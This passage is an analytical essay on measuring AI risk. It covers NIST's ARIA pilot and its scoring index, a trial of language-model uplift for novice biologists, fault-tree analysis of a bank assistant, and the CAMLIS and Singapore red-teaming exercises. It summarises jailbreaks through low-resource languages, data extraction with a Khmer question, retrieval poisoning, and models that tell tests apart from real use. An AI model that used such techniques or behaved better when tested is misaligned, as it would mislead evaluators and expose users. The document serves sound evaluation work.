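Splitting the chain into steps also reduces the number of users a study needs. If two in 1,000 allergic users eat nuts, a study would need about 1,500 of them for a 95% chance of observing even one case, and no ethics board would approve a study that let this happen. Faulty recipes, missed warnings and decisions to cook are all much more common, so a smaller study can estimate the rate of each separately.

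### How ARIA tests an application

ARIA puts each application through three kinds of test. In model testing, a script sends a fixed set of prompts to confirm that the application can do what its developers claim. In red-teaming, people try to break its guardrails. In field testing, people use it more or less as they would at home. According to *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024), following one application through all three should show how its capabilities connect to risks, and the risks to good and bad impacts.

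The pilot had three scenarios:

| Scenario | Ways to break the guardrail | Risk under study |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers: discuss a series without giving away the plot | Reveal a plot twist, or withhold harmless facts about the show | Easier access to private data, intellectual property or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner: suggest food that fits a user's diet | Include an ingredient the user has ruled out, or withhold a recipe the user asked for | Worse performance for some groups of users than for others |
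| Pathfinder: help to plan a trip | State a falsehood with confidence, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu | Confabulation, meaning false content that a model states confidently |

The field tests match the steps of the chain quite closely. Under the evaluation plan, they examine whether people encounter potentially harmful or helpful information in regular use, whether they perceive it, and what they then intend to do. An earlier version, *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), included questions about how often people encountered such information and how many violations red-teamers could produce. By August 2024, the questions were whether people encountered it and whether red-teamers could produce violations at all. Yes-or-no questions suit a small pilot, but a risk assessor needs the frequencies. The draft also included a question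 about differences between demographic groups, which the later list omits.

The evidence comes from annotations and questionnaires. Trained annotators read the dialogues from all three kinds of test and label guardrail violations, out-of-date information and unnatural conversation, among other things. The human testers fill in the questionnaires. Field testers rate qualities such as the application's accuracy on a seven-point scale, and say whether it revealed spoilers or ignored dietary restrictions. They also report how much they trust it and how likely they would be to watch the programme, prepare the meal or take the trip. Red-teamers report how many attacks succeeded, how much effort the attacks took, and whether it was obvious when one had worked. This last point matters for the second step of the chain, because an ordinary user is more likely to miss a violation that even an attacker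 finds hard to recognise.

Using both sources helps because an annotator can find an error that the tester missed, and a tester can report that an answer with no errors was useless. When the two disagree about a violation, the tester may have been exposed to it without noticing, which should worry an assessor.

### What a spoiler can stand for

NIST used fictional plots as a proxy for personal data because it did not want to experiment with real data. Schwartz and colleagues describe the method as removing the "what" of a risk and keeping the "how". Someone who tries to get an application to reveal a plot's ending is seeking information it should protect, and the same techniques may work on more serious secrets. A harmless proxy also lets NIST recruit ordinary volunteers and reuse the scenario for years.

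How well a proxy works depends on which step in the chain from output to effect it has to represent. Pathfinder is barely a proxy, because a false flight time is a real confabulation and could make a traveller miss a connection. The meal planner also represents allergy risks fairly directly, but the risk it officially studies is unequal performance between groups, and showing that would require enough testers in each group to compare them.

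The spoiler scenario is furthest from the risk it represents. It may be a good proxy for the output step, where the application either protects the information or doesn't. At the later steps the resemblance breaks down, for three reasons:

- The loss is different in kind. A spoiled ending costs somebody an evening's suspense, and nothing about that loss helps to estimate the cost of identity theft.
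- In the field test, the person who sees the spoiler is also the person it harms, and she asked the application to protect her from it. With a leak of private data, the user may be delighted to have the information and the victim may never learn of the conversation.
- The controls are different. Banks check for fraud after a leak of account details. Nothing comparable stands between a viewer and a plot twist she has already read.

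The evaluation plan refers to building tools from "validated proxies", which implies a further experiment. NIST could, for example, give the same applications a file of invented personal records to protect and see whether the applications that leak more spoilers also leak more records. A strong correlation would support using spoilers to measure leaks, but spoilers still would not measure what happens to the people whose records have leaked.

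### Five organisations, seven applications

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, who wrote up the pilot for NIST, report that five organisations submitted seven applications. Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues and made 1,582 annotations in all. Four of them made the 964 annotations that concern risk, which include a decision on whether the application violated a guardrail:

| Did the application violate a guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
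|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | none listed |
| No decision, because of the answer to the previous question | 223 | none listed |

Calibration generally means getting annotators to apply a question in the same way. Among the clear yes-or-no answers, the share of violations was 29% before calibration and 18% after. Some of this fall may come from a change in which judgements were included, because the two figures cover very different numbers of them. The fall therefore doesn't show that calibration exposed a third of the violations as mistakes. The choice of denominator matters just as much, since the 185 violations recorded before calibration are 29% of the clear answers but 19% of all 964 annotations.

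These percentages don't measure the chance that a user will encounter a violation. They are shares of annotations, and several annotators may have labelled the same dialogue. They also combine results from people who were trying to break the guardrails with results from people who weren't, and they group leaks with unnecessary refusals, which usually have quite different consequences.

The 111 cases in which an annotator couldn't decide make up more than a tenth of the uncalibrated total, even though NIST deliberately kept the scenarios simple. Some may have required knowledge the annotator lacked, since only someone who knows a series can tell whether a detail spoils it. An ordinary user is in a similar position when an application gives her a false fact about a city she has never visited.

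### Recomputing the meal planner's score

ARIA summarises its results in the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. "Contextual robustness" is an application's ability to keep working as it should in the different settings where people use it. The index is a tree whose leaves are individual answers and annotations, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher numbers mean more risk. Each point above the leaves summarises the points below it, up to a single number at the top. The pilot planned for several kinds of risk but computed the index for only one, the risk that an application is not "valid and reliable", which roughly means that it fails to do its job.

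NIST published example trees for three of the applications, with enough figures to check the arithmetic. For the meal planner, the five annotation scores in model testing were 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95. Their mean is 6.30. The other tests work as follows:

| Kind of test | Annotators' score | Testers' questionnaire score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | none | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
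| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |

Each combined score is the mean of the scores to its left, and the headline score of 6.30 is the largest of the three. The annotators' scores are also means of the items below them. The only exception is the field testers' questionnaire, where 2.03 is the median of five items rather than their mean, 2.46. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the index takes the maximum at the top and means below it, with medians in parts of the field testing. The other two published trees fit the same rule to within rounding, and NIST used a similar one in a worked example for prospective participants.

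The meal planner's headline result comes entirely from a script. Seven of its eight prompts ask how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations for a vegetarian, a nut allergy, a $50 budget and so on, and the eighth asks about cheese. People who used the application to plan meals of their own choosing gave it a much better score. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that these users missed problems that annotators caught, that the model performs poorly on automated single prompts, or that the script doesn't resemble real use. They also note that the high scores come from small samples. An assessor would want to know which explanation is right, because the field test understates the risk if users missed problems, and the headline result overstates it if the script doesn't resemble real use.

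An average would let two good results hide a bad one, and would give the meal planner a reassuring 4.16. The maximum avoids this, but it also favors results that random error has pushed up. If three tests have the same true score and independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the largest result will be too high by about 0.85 of a standard deviation on average. The bias gets worse when one test is much smaller than the others, because small samples produce the most extreme results.

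Because the headline score is a maximum, it can also come from different kinds of evidence for different applications. The travel planner's 2.88 came from red-teaming, the TV application's 4.29 from field testing and the meal planner's 6.30 from model testing. A reader who sees only the scores could easily assume they measure the same thing. NIST warns against comparing the applications, and Greenberg and colleagues say the index isn't ready for ranking models because it doesn't yet account for uncertainty.

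The TV application's headline risk score of 4.29 mostly reflects field testers' lukewarm view of its answers, which is fair to include in a measure of validity but has little to do with spoilers. The application was supposed to avoid spoilers, and the questionnaire item on whether it had revealed any scored 0.0, the lowest possible risk. Three other items, on whether its answers were unhelpful, incomplete or dissatisfying, scored 5.00. The median of the five items was therefore 5.00, which raised the field-test score to 4.29 and made it the headline score. If NIST had used the mean, the field-test score would have been 3.46, and the headline score would have been 3.55, from red-teaming.

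NIST would probably respond that nobody should look only at the number at the top of the tree. Its slides describe the score as the whole tree, and Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division behind ARIA, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is "often insufficient" to describe an AI system. The recomputation above supports him, because the useful information is in the lower levels. It was possible only because NIST published those levels.

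### What the index leaves out

The "risk" number combines user experience with expert judgement, but the items it uses leave it far from a measure of impact. The field-test part of the tree uses five questionnaire items, covering helpfulness, accuracy, completeness, satisfaction and whether the tester noticed a violation. It leaves out trust and reliance. The published index also doesn't use the answers NIST collected about how likely testers were to cook the meal or take the trip, although action is the step nearest to impact.

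One reason may be that NIST matched the questions to the concept of validity and reliability only after testing had finished. It plans to do this at the design stage in future. Trust is also hard to score as a risk, because it benefits a user when a travel planner is accurate but makes each error more dangerous when the planner is inaccurate. An answer about trust therefore can't be read as higher or lower risk until somebody combines it with the facts about that dialogue.

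Averages can't do that combining. In the recipe example, the number that mattered was the share of users who received a faulty recipe, missed the fault *and* meant to cook. ARIA collects the ingredients for it in every field-test session:

| Step | Evidence from a field-test session | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The annotator's label for a guardrail violation | How often people outside the test make such requests |
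| Interpretation | The tester's answer on whether she saw a violation | What she believed about the particular error |
| Action | Her stated likelihood of cooking, watching or travelling | What she did afterwards |
| Consequence | None | What happened to her or to others |
| Controls | None | Whether anything else would have stopped the harm |

An assessor with the session records could count the sessions in which an annotator found a violation, the tester did not, and the tester said she was likely to act. That count would be more useful than the headline score for estimating impact. The index summarises each item across sessions before combining it with others, so it cannot show whether the testers who would have acted were the ones who received bad advice.

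Even the field testers' answers about whether they would act on an output are limited evidence of what people do, because the testers were told to suppose that they wanted to plan a meal or a trip. Someone who has no trip to take loses nothing by saying "likely", and she has no reason to check the train times as she would before paying for a ticket. Stated intentions could therefore overstate how much people act on errors, or understate it, since a person in a hurry may follow advice that she would have questioned in a test.

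Greenberg and colleagues also use small samples of 19 field testers, 51 red-teamers and 196 annotated sessions. A harm that affects two users in 1,000 would have only about a 4% chance of appearing among 19 testers. Across the whole pilot, two annotators made only 65 annotations in the category that includes superfluous information. The superfluous information item nevertheless has the highest score in the field tests, and its scores for the three published applications are almost identical (7.41, 7.42 and 7.42). Three unrelated applications are unlikely to give superfluous information to so nearly the same degree, so the item probably doesn't distinguish between them. Without it, the annotators' field-test score for the meal planner would fall from 3.56 to 2.92.

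Most of these limitations are to be expected in a pilot. Under the evaluation plan, ARIA would involve hundreds of red-teamers and thousands of field testers once it is fully running, and NIST is working on weights for the items and ways to carry uncertainty up the tree. In September 2026, NIST issued an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* that sets out the components of such an evaluation for others to use. More testers would make the existing measurements more precise, but measuring consequences rather than intentions would require NIST to contact people again after the session or give them a real goal to pursue from the start.

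### A trial with a comparison group

ARIA also has no comparison group. Someone planning a meal without the application would probably use a search engine, and might end up with an equally bad recipe. To measure the effect of access to a model, a study has to compare people who have access with people who don't.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues measured how much language models help novices with laboratory biology. Models had been doing well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, raising the worry that they could help untrained people make a biological weapon. The team randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with the internet alone or with language models as well. The participants then attempted practical tasks that together stand in for the laboratory work of producing a virus. Random assignment makes the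 groups alike on average, so the difference between their results estimates the uplift from language models.

The primary result was null. Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could only have detected a very large effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with models to six points better. A six-point improvement would nearly double the baseline rate, so the null result does not establish that models provide no uplift.

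Other results weakly suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could have moderately reduced success or greatly increased it. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the primary result. They also found signs that participants with models got further through the intermediate steps, even when they didn't finish.

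The trial's age is the other limitation. It ran in the summer of 2025, and both the models and people's skill in using them have changed since. A novice with a current model might achieve more than the 2025 result suggests. The trial's more lasting contribution is the methodological point that a model can answer laboratory questions well without making a novice much better at laboratory work. The novice still has to ask for the right thing, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the steps by hand. In the terms of the recipe example, the later probabilities were so low that much of what the model could do did not show in the novices' results.

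Even this trial does not measure impact, because someone who can complete a harmless stand-in would still need a motive, materials and a way to evade controls to carry out an attack. It does, however, measure what people managed to do, whereas ARIA records what they said they would do. Guidance on such studies is still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026; SI is short for super intelligence) announced a public draft in November 2026, with comments open until 22 February.

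### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) concludes that results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a more general problem it calls the "evaluation gap". It adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which neither ARIA nor the laboratory trial was designed to address. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the estimate for the first term of the chain would be too low.

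Tests can overstate or understate real-world effects. In the laboratory trial, written tests overstated how much help novices received. The meal planner's script may likewise have exaggerated its problems. But a test can also miss a request that a million users will make next month, or a harm that takes a year to appear. An assessor therefore can't adjust every test result by a standard amount. She has to ask which step of the chain the test left out, and whether the omission made the risk look larger or smaller.

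In *Reality Check* (2025), Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues separate first-order effects, such as whether an output is accurate or toxic, from second-order effects, the longer-term outcomes of people using a system. Second-order effects include changes in users' behaviour, in jobs and in the wider culture. They argue that conventional tests capture only first-order effects because they put single, fixed prompts to a model with no user present. They call for a new "ecosystem" of evaluation that studies people using AI in context and gathers enough detail about the setting for decision-makers to interpret what happened.

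*Reality Check* is a position paper that argues for a programme without testing it, and several of its authors, including Schwartz, Waters and Hall, had helped to design ARIA. Its diagnosis is still convincing. The pilot illustrates the problem better than the paper could, because its headline score came from a script about hamburgers even though the programme was built around human users.

The proposals are harder to reconcile with the pace of releases. A developer who has to decide next month whether to release a model can't wait for a year-long study of how it affects people's habits, and by the time the study ends, its subjects will be using a different model.

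Some of the steps are quicker to study than people's habits. In a field test, researchers could ask participants two weeks later whether they had cooked the meal, and have a second group plan the same meal with a search engine. The follow-up would replace a stated intention with a reported action, and the second group would provide a baseline, without the wait for long-term effects. For allergies, asking whether users had checked the ingredients would be safer than waiting for an allergic reaction to show that they hadn't.

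## Mapping which risks lead to which impacts

The recipe example linked one kind of failure to one kind of harm. A real assessment may start with dozens of findings and several possible harms, and some harms happen only when two failures coincide. Assessors have to work out which failures can lead to which harms before estimating how often that happens. The methods range from sorted lists to the tree diagrams engineers use for nuclear reactors.

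Suppose a bank's AI assistant answers questions, looks up accounts and makes payments. A red team finds that it sometimes reveals a customer's details to a stranger, makes a payment without asking the account holder to confirm it, or tells a customer that a scammer's message is genuine.

### Sorting findings and tabulating impacts

A risk taxonomy is a set of defined categories for sorting findings. The bank might file the leak under privacy, the unconfirmed payment under security and the bad assurance under false information. This requires written findings and category definitions clear enough that two people would file the same finding in the same place. Sorting groups repeated findings and shows which categories nobody has tested. But it doesn't show what consequences a finding could have, and the number of findings in a category depends heavily on where the testers looked.

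Taxonomies can also mix different kinds of thing. Prompt injection is a technique, a data leak is a failure and fraud is an impact, so a list containing all three offers three places to file one event. A cross-tabulation avoids this by putting risks in the rows and impacts in the columns:

| Risk | Fraud | Loss of privacy | Payments made by mistake | Poor financial decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
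| Data leak | yes | yes | | |
| Missing confirmation step | yes | | yes | |
| False advice | yes | | | yes |

Mapping risks to impacts in a table also requires a list of impacts, which has to come from people who know the business, from complaints or from past losses. Each "yes" in the table needs a reason. The row for a risk shows every impact that fixing it might reduce, and the column for an impact shows its possible causes. An empty cell is ambiguous because the analyst may have ruled the link out or nobody may have thought of it.

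The table's main weakness is in the fraud column, where all three entries look alike. In this bank, a leak leads to fraud only if the confirmation step is also missing, while false advice is enough by itself. The table can't show this difference because it only pairs individual risks with impacts.

### Event trees and fault trees

Tree diagrams can record which risks lead to which impacts. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

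An event tree works forward from a failure, branching wherever a safeguard or a person could stop the sequence or let it continue. Suppose the bank's assistant leaks account details to a stranger 300 times a year. In 280 cases, the stranger does nothing with them, and the customer loses some privacy but no money. In the other 20, the stranger asks the assistant for a payment. The assistant asks the account holder to confirm 14 of these payments, and the holder refuses each time. It skips this step for the remaining six, and the account holders lose the money.

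An analyst drawing the tree needs a starting failure, the safeguards in the order they would act, and some idea of what follows when each one works or fails. Even before numbers are added, the tree shows outcomes that fall short of fraud. But it covers only what begins with the leak, so it leaves out false advice, and each starting failure needs its own tree. Trees also grow quickly, since ten yes-or-no branches in a row can produce 1,024 endings.

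A fault tree starts from the harm, called the top event, and works backward. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. For the bank, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or",

$$\text{fraud} = (\text{leak} \land \text{missing confirmation}) \lor \text{false advice}$$

The tree also gives the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. Here, one set is the leak together with the missing confirmation, and the other is false advice alone. To prevent every fraud, the bank needs to remove only one failure from each set.

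A fault tree needs a precisely defined harm and someone who knows which failures are needed to cause it. It leaves out any harm not chosen as a top event, so the fraud tree omits the 294 leaks that violated customers' privacy but lost them no money. Simple gates also treat a failure as either present or absent, but this assistant skips the confirmation step only some of the time.

### How much each risk contributes

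With the structure in place, it is possible to say how much a risk matters to an impact. A risk's contribution is the share of the impact that would disappear if someone removed the risk:

$$C_i = \frac{H - H_{-i}}{H}$$

Here $H$ is the size of the impact as things stand and $H_{-i}$ is its size without risk $i$.

Suppose the assistant leads to 10 frauds a year. Six are those in the event tree, which require both the leak and the missing confirmation step, and four come from false advice. Fixing the leak would prevent 60% of the frauds, adding the confirmation step would also prevent 60%, and eliminating the false advice would prevent 40%. These shares add up to 160% because the six frauds that require two causes are counted under both. A pie chart would therefore misrepresent the contributions.

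The joint cause also makes a ranked list a poor guide to repairs:

| What the bank repairs | Frauds prevented | Frauds left |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 6 | 4 |
| Confirmation step | 6 | 4 |
| False advice | 4 | 6 |
| Leak and confirmation step | 6 | 4 |
| Leak and false advice | 10 | 0 |
| Confirmation step and false advice | 10 | 0 |

A bank that can afford two repairs prevents six of the ten frauds if it makes the top two on the list, but all ten if it makes one of those and the lowest-ranked. After the bank closes the leak, the missing step contributes nothing to the remaining frauds and false advice contributes 100%, so the analyst has to recalculate the contributions after every repair.

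If fraud were the only impact, the bank could choose between fixing the leak and fixing the confirmation step by cost. It should then fix the confirmation step, because ordinary software can force a confirmation before every payment, which is probably cheaper than making a language model never reveal account details. But in the cross-tabulation, the leak also causes 300 privacy losses a year, which a confirmation step doesn't prevent. Each risk contributes separately to each impact, so the bank has to consider a risk's whole row when deciding what to fix.

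The second repair to the same cut set still has a little value, because repairs are seldom perfect. If fixing the confirmation step prevents 90% of the six frauds, 0.6 a year remain. A leak repair that independently prevents 90% of those would prevent another 0.54. An equally effective repair to the false advice would prevent 3.6, so it should still come first, but a bank that faced a much larger loss might reasonably pay for both repairs to the cut set.

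Some managers will want shares that add up to 100%. Dividing each fraud equally among its causes gives 30% to the leak, 30% to the missing step and 40% to the false advice. These shares might be a fair way to split a bill between three departments, but they are a misleading guide to repairs because they rank the false advice first, and fixing it prevents the fewest frauds.

Contributions can also add up to less than 100%. If the assistant had two separate leaks and a fraudster could use either, closing only one would prevent no frauds. Each leak's contribution would be zero, although closing both would prevent six frauds. Attackers also find substitutes outside the system. If there is a single leak, but fraudsters would buy the same details elsewhere in four of the six cases, closing it prevents only two frauds and its contribution is 20%. $H_{-i}$ therefore has to include the frauds that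 people would commit by another route.

The result also depends on how finely the taxonomy divides the risks. Splitting false advice into advice about emails and advice about phone calls, with two frauds each, would give two risks at 20%. Both would then look minor, though the assistant hasn't changed. The bank needs records or estimates of the ten frauds, which red-teaming can't supply.

### Tracing pathways in both directions

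Neither kind of tree was made for AI. Jackson and colleagues note that the classical methods assume analysts can identify in advance most ways a system can fail. A language model takes open-ended requests, reaches its answers by an opaque process and can make errors that look like correct answers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adds that engineers can break a power grid into parts with known failure rates but can't do the same with a neural network.

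This is a serious objection to drawing a fault tree of a model's insides, but a weaker one to drawing a fault tree of the system around the model. Most of the bank's tree concerns payments, confirmations and customers, which the bank understands well, and the tree can show the model as a single box whose failures the red team helps find. The harder problem is knowing which trees to draw.

Wisakanto and colleagues approach that problem by tracing pathways from both ends. Their pathways have six elements, which they illustrate with a system that consults a collection of documents before it answers:

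| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect: a capability, a field of knowledge or a means of access | The system adds outside documents to its collection |
| Hazard close to the source | Someone could plant a misleading document there |
| Intermediate step | The system processes and stores the document |
| Propagation operator: how the risk moves on or grows | The system retrieves the document during routine work and acts on it |
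| Hazard close to the impact | The system forwards sensitive data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect: the area of life where the harm occurs | People's privacy and security |

Forward tracing starts with a capability and works down the table to what it could lead to, often using event trees. Backward tracing starts with a harm and works up the table to what it would require, often using fault trees. Each method can find what the other misses. In the bank example, the event tree for the leak missed the false advice, and the fault tree for fraud missed the loss of privacy. Backward tracing may also reach a cause that nobody has tested, which the next red-team exercise can target.

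To choose starting points, assessors work through a taxonomy of capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (the inputs, connections and surroundings that let the system act) and impact domains. For each aspect, they imagine the highest level plausible for the system, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from doing a task badly, as with all three of the bank's failures, and harm from doing it well, as when a scammer gets an excellent script. They also check pairs of aspects, because a combination may open a pathway that neither does alone, as with the bank's leak and missing confirmation.

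The propagation operators are meant to account for slow, diffuse harms, which single test sessions tend to miss. In one example, a medical system's diagnoses are slightly skewed against a group of patients. Small harms accumulate with use, other hospitals adopt similar models and repeat the skew, and doctors adapt their practice to the system. This process would be hard to represent in a fault tree with one top event. But naming the mechanisms doesn't establish how strong they are, and Wisakanto and colleagues expect most estimates of the societal steps to rest on structured expert judgement.

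Red-team results are evidence about one step in a pathway. In a hypothetical example from Wisakanto and colleagues, a red team bypasses a safety filter in 30% of attempts. An assessor would check how well the test conditions match the pathway, then record the 30% as partial evidence for the step in which someone bypasses the safety guidelines. She would still need estimates for the other steps. The written record lets later readers dispute one step without rejecting the rest.

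Finally, assessors map each scenario to broad dimensions of harm, such as failure of critical infrastructure or breakdown of governance, in effect producing a larger cross-tabulation. A report card then gives each group of aspects the risk level of its worst scenario. This stops mild scenarios from diluting a severe one, but it could count the same harm twice, as in the bank example. The leak and the missing confirmation might sit in different groups that both take their risk level from the same six frauds, and a reader who funded fixes for the two highest-rated groups would then pay twice to prevent the same frauds.

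The method needs experts from several fields, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may anchor on the categories and examples they are given. They deliberately choose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". That choice seems right for a developer with a general-purpose model, but less so for the bank, which has one product and could draw its trees in an afternoon.

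There is little evidence yet on how well the method works. The 2025 paper reports favourable comments from expert reviewers and describes the accompanying spreadsheet as an alpha version in initial user testing. Jackson and colleagues call the approach "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of them, so the endorsement isn't independent. A useful trial would be to give two teams the same system and check whether they find the same pathways.

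### A taxonomy in use at CAMLIS 2024

That trial would also test the categories, since two teams can't compare their maps if they use the same words differently. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming event meant partly to assess whether a government taxonomy was useful to red-teamers. The taxonomy was NIST AI 600-1, a companion to NIST's risk framework that covers the risks of generative AI. The event also aimed to find weaknesses in the systems being tested and in their owners' security. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, organised it with a US government partner the paper doesn't name, and held it in October 2024 alongside CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security.

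Four model owners submitted systems, including a text-to-video generator and software that answers questions about documents. The organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers in the online red-teaming for NIST's ARIA pilot, which had enrolled 457 people. The testers worked in two teams and tried to produce the bad outputs described by six risk categories. They then judged how useful the taxonomy had been for each category.

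The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays reporting by Wired, gives the best-known result, that around 40 testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. It lists the targets as Meta's Llama model, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence. The testers also reportedly found some of the NIST categories too vague to be useful.

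The figure of 139 shows that skilled people could get past these safeguards in many ways, but it is hard to conclude more from it. It is a count of methods that doesn't include the number of attempts or any measure of severity, and many of the methods may exploit the same weakness. If one repair would stop 50 of them, the owner has far fewer than 139 problems. Mapping risks to impacts would require grouping the methods by the weakness they exploit and then linking them to the harms they could cause.

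The complaint about vague categories is more relevant to mapping. The Decoder doesn't identify the vague categories, but one harm it lists, unhealthy emotional bonds between users and AI tools, shows how testers could disagree. If a chatbot tells a lonely user that it missed her, one tester may record a violation and another may see ordinary politeness. The definition would have to state what makes a bond unhealthy and perhaps how long it must last, though a short test couldn't observe that duration. To measure the problem, organisers could have two testers classify the same findings separately and count how often they agree.

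In another reported finding, testers got Llama to share information about joining terrorist groups by writing in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. A taxonomy of harms would classify this as something like violent extremism, which describes the possible impact well but not the weakness. The fix probably lies in how the safeguards handle those languages, and the same gap might let through material from every other category. The finding therefore needs separate labels for weakness and impact, as in Microsoft's ontology.

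The organisers never released the full report, so nobody outside the exercise can use it to do this grouping. A participant confirms this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a short blog post, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025. According to The Decoder, several people told Wired that officials had withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the evidence that the report was not published is much stronger than the evidence for why.

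### One list of biases in nine countries

Kennedy and colleagues describe a common criticism that well-known taxonomies are too general for most exercises because norms and ways of speaking differ from place to place. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) covers an exercise that tested this directly, run by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence. In November 2024, the exercise brought together 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. They looked for cultural bias in four language models, first in English and then in a regional language, while writing as ordinary users would.

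Before the event, each country's specialists chose the three kinds of bias that worried them most from a list of nine. IMDA had adapted the list from the nine categories in BBQ, a benchmark for social biases in the English-speaking United States. Gender, geography and socio-economic status each made the top three in five countries, while no country chose disability or sexual orientation. Geography was IMDA's addition to the BBQ categories. IMDA had left out BBQ's physical appearance category, but the South Koreans asked for it anyway, and India added caste, which was on neither list.

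Only some of the headings carried over, and even those that did can change in meaning. Vietnamese participants chose age, but they were concerned about bias against the young, because their society gives older people more respect. A test for insults to the elderly would fit the label "age bias" but miss the bias these participants had in mind.

Recognising a failure can also take local knowledge. One tester asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and the model named them Kok Wei, Siva and Razif. A Singaporean would see from the names that the gambler is Chinese, the drunk Indian and the drug user Malay, but a reader elsewhere might not. The specialists had already listed the drunken Indian as a local stereotype.

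Annotators reviewed the responses that testers flagged as biased and accepted 1,335 of 2,209. The acceptance rates were:

| Category | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Geography or national identity | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Gender | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Socio-economic status | 46.2% | 66.2% |
| Unique to one country | 44.3% | 77.3% |
| All categories | 49.2% | 67.2% |

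The order of the categories almost reverses between the two columns. Race, religion or ethnicity ranks first in English and last in the regional languages, and the reverse is true of biases unique to one country. A developer who set priorities from the English results would give those local biases the lowest priority.

These percentages are shares of flagged responses, which exclude harmless ones, so they don't measure how often the models gave biased answers. IMDA nonetheless writes that 55.6% of "all prompts" about race, religion or ethnicity succeeded. Staff linked to IMDA judged the English responses, while an annotator from each country judged those in that country's language, so part of the gap may come from stricter judging in English. It may also come from testers being more fluent in their first language. IMDA treats the results as "indicative signals" and lists further confounders,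 including how widespread a bias is in each culture. The unique category also has only 79 flagged responses in English and 119 in the regional languages.

The 2026 challenge, which had over 80 participants from 14 countries, avoided the problem of cultural judgement by testing for data leaks. Participants tried to extract planted secrets from simulated applications, so it was clear whether an attack had succeeded. IMDA's initial observations, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), describe one participant who needed 58 techniques and just over an hour to get the data from an application in English, while a single simple question in Khmer worked at once. This is only one participant's experience, but IMDA reports the same tendency more generally in languages for which the applications weren't tuned.

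"Data leak" thus means the same thing in Khmer as in English, but the safeguards against it may work far less well in Khmer, so a success rate measured in one language may not hold in the other. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, IMDA's Darshini Ramiah warns that safeguards which look robust in English can "quietly fail" when users switch language or script, or use regional slang.

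### Shared and local taxonomies

The main reason for a shared taxonomy is to make findings comparable. If two organisations define a data leak differently, neither can use the other's findings, and an assessor can't tell whether a second exercise confirmed the first or tested something else. IMDA argues that no single party can test every language and culture, so countries need a consistent method if they are to rely on each other's results. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, calls for a "common language" for describing attackers, with the description fixed before testing starts, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Fixing the description early makes it harder to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

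Collecting everyone's categories isn't enough to produce such a language. According to Zhang, the MIT AI Risk Repository brings together more than 1,700 risks from the literature, and Jackson and colleagues note that many of its entries overlap. The repository can help an assessor find risks they have forgotten, but it would not work for calculating contributions, because overlapping entries would count the same harm more than once.

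The argument for local taxonomies is that a shared one can miss local risks. Caste wasn't on the list until Indian specialists added it, and a red team using only the original categories could have reported no problems without ever testing for it. Local definitions also help annotators know what to look for, as with the three prisoners. But local taxonomies cost more, since every country needs its own specialists and training, and they make it easier to remove an embarrassing category by redefining it.

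A layered taxonomy gets most of the benefit of both. Wisakanto and colleagues fix the upper levels of theirs and let assessors add specific hazards at the bottom. Singapore's organisers did something similar with four common categories and a fifth for each country's own concerns. The common categories work reasonably well for comparison, provided that nobody reads too much into the rates. The fifth is weaker because it puts Indian caste bias and Vietnamese age bias under one label, so its 77.3% averages things that have little in common. Keeping the local label beside the shared one would take almost no extra work and would let analysts regroup the findings later if caste turned out to need its own category.

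## Estimating risk in numbers from test results

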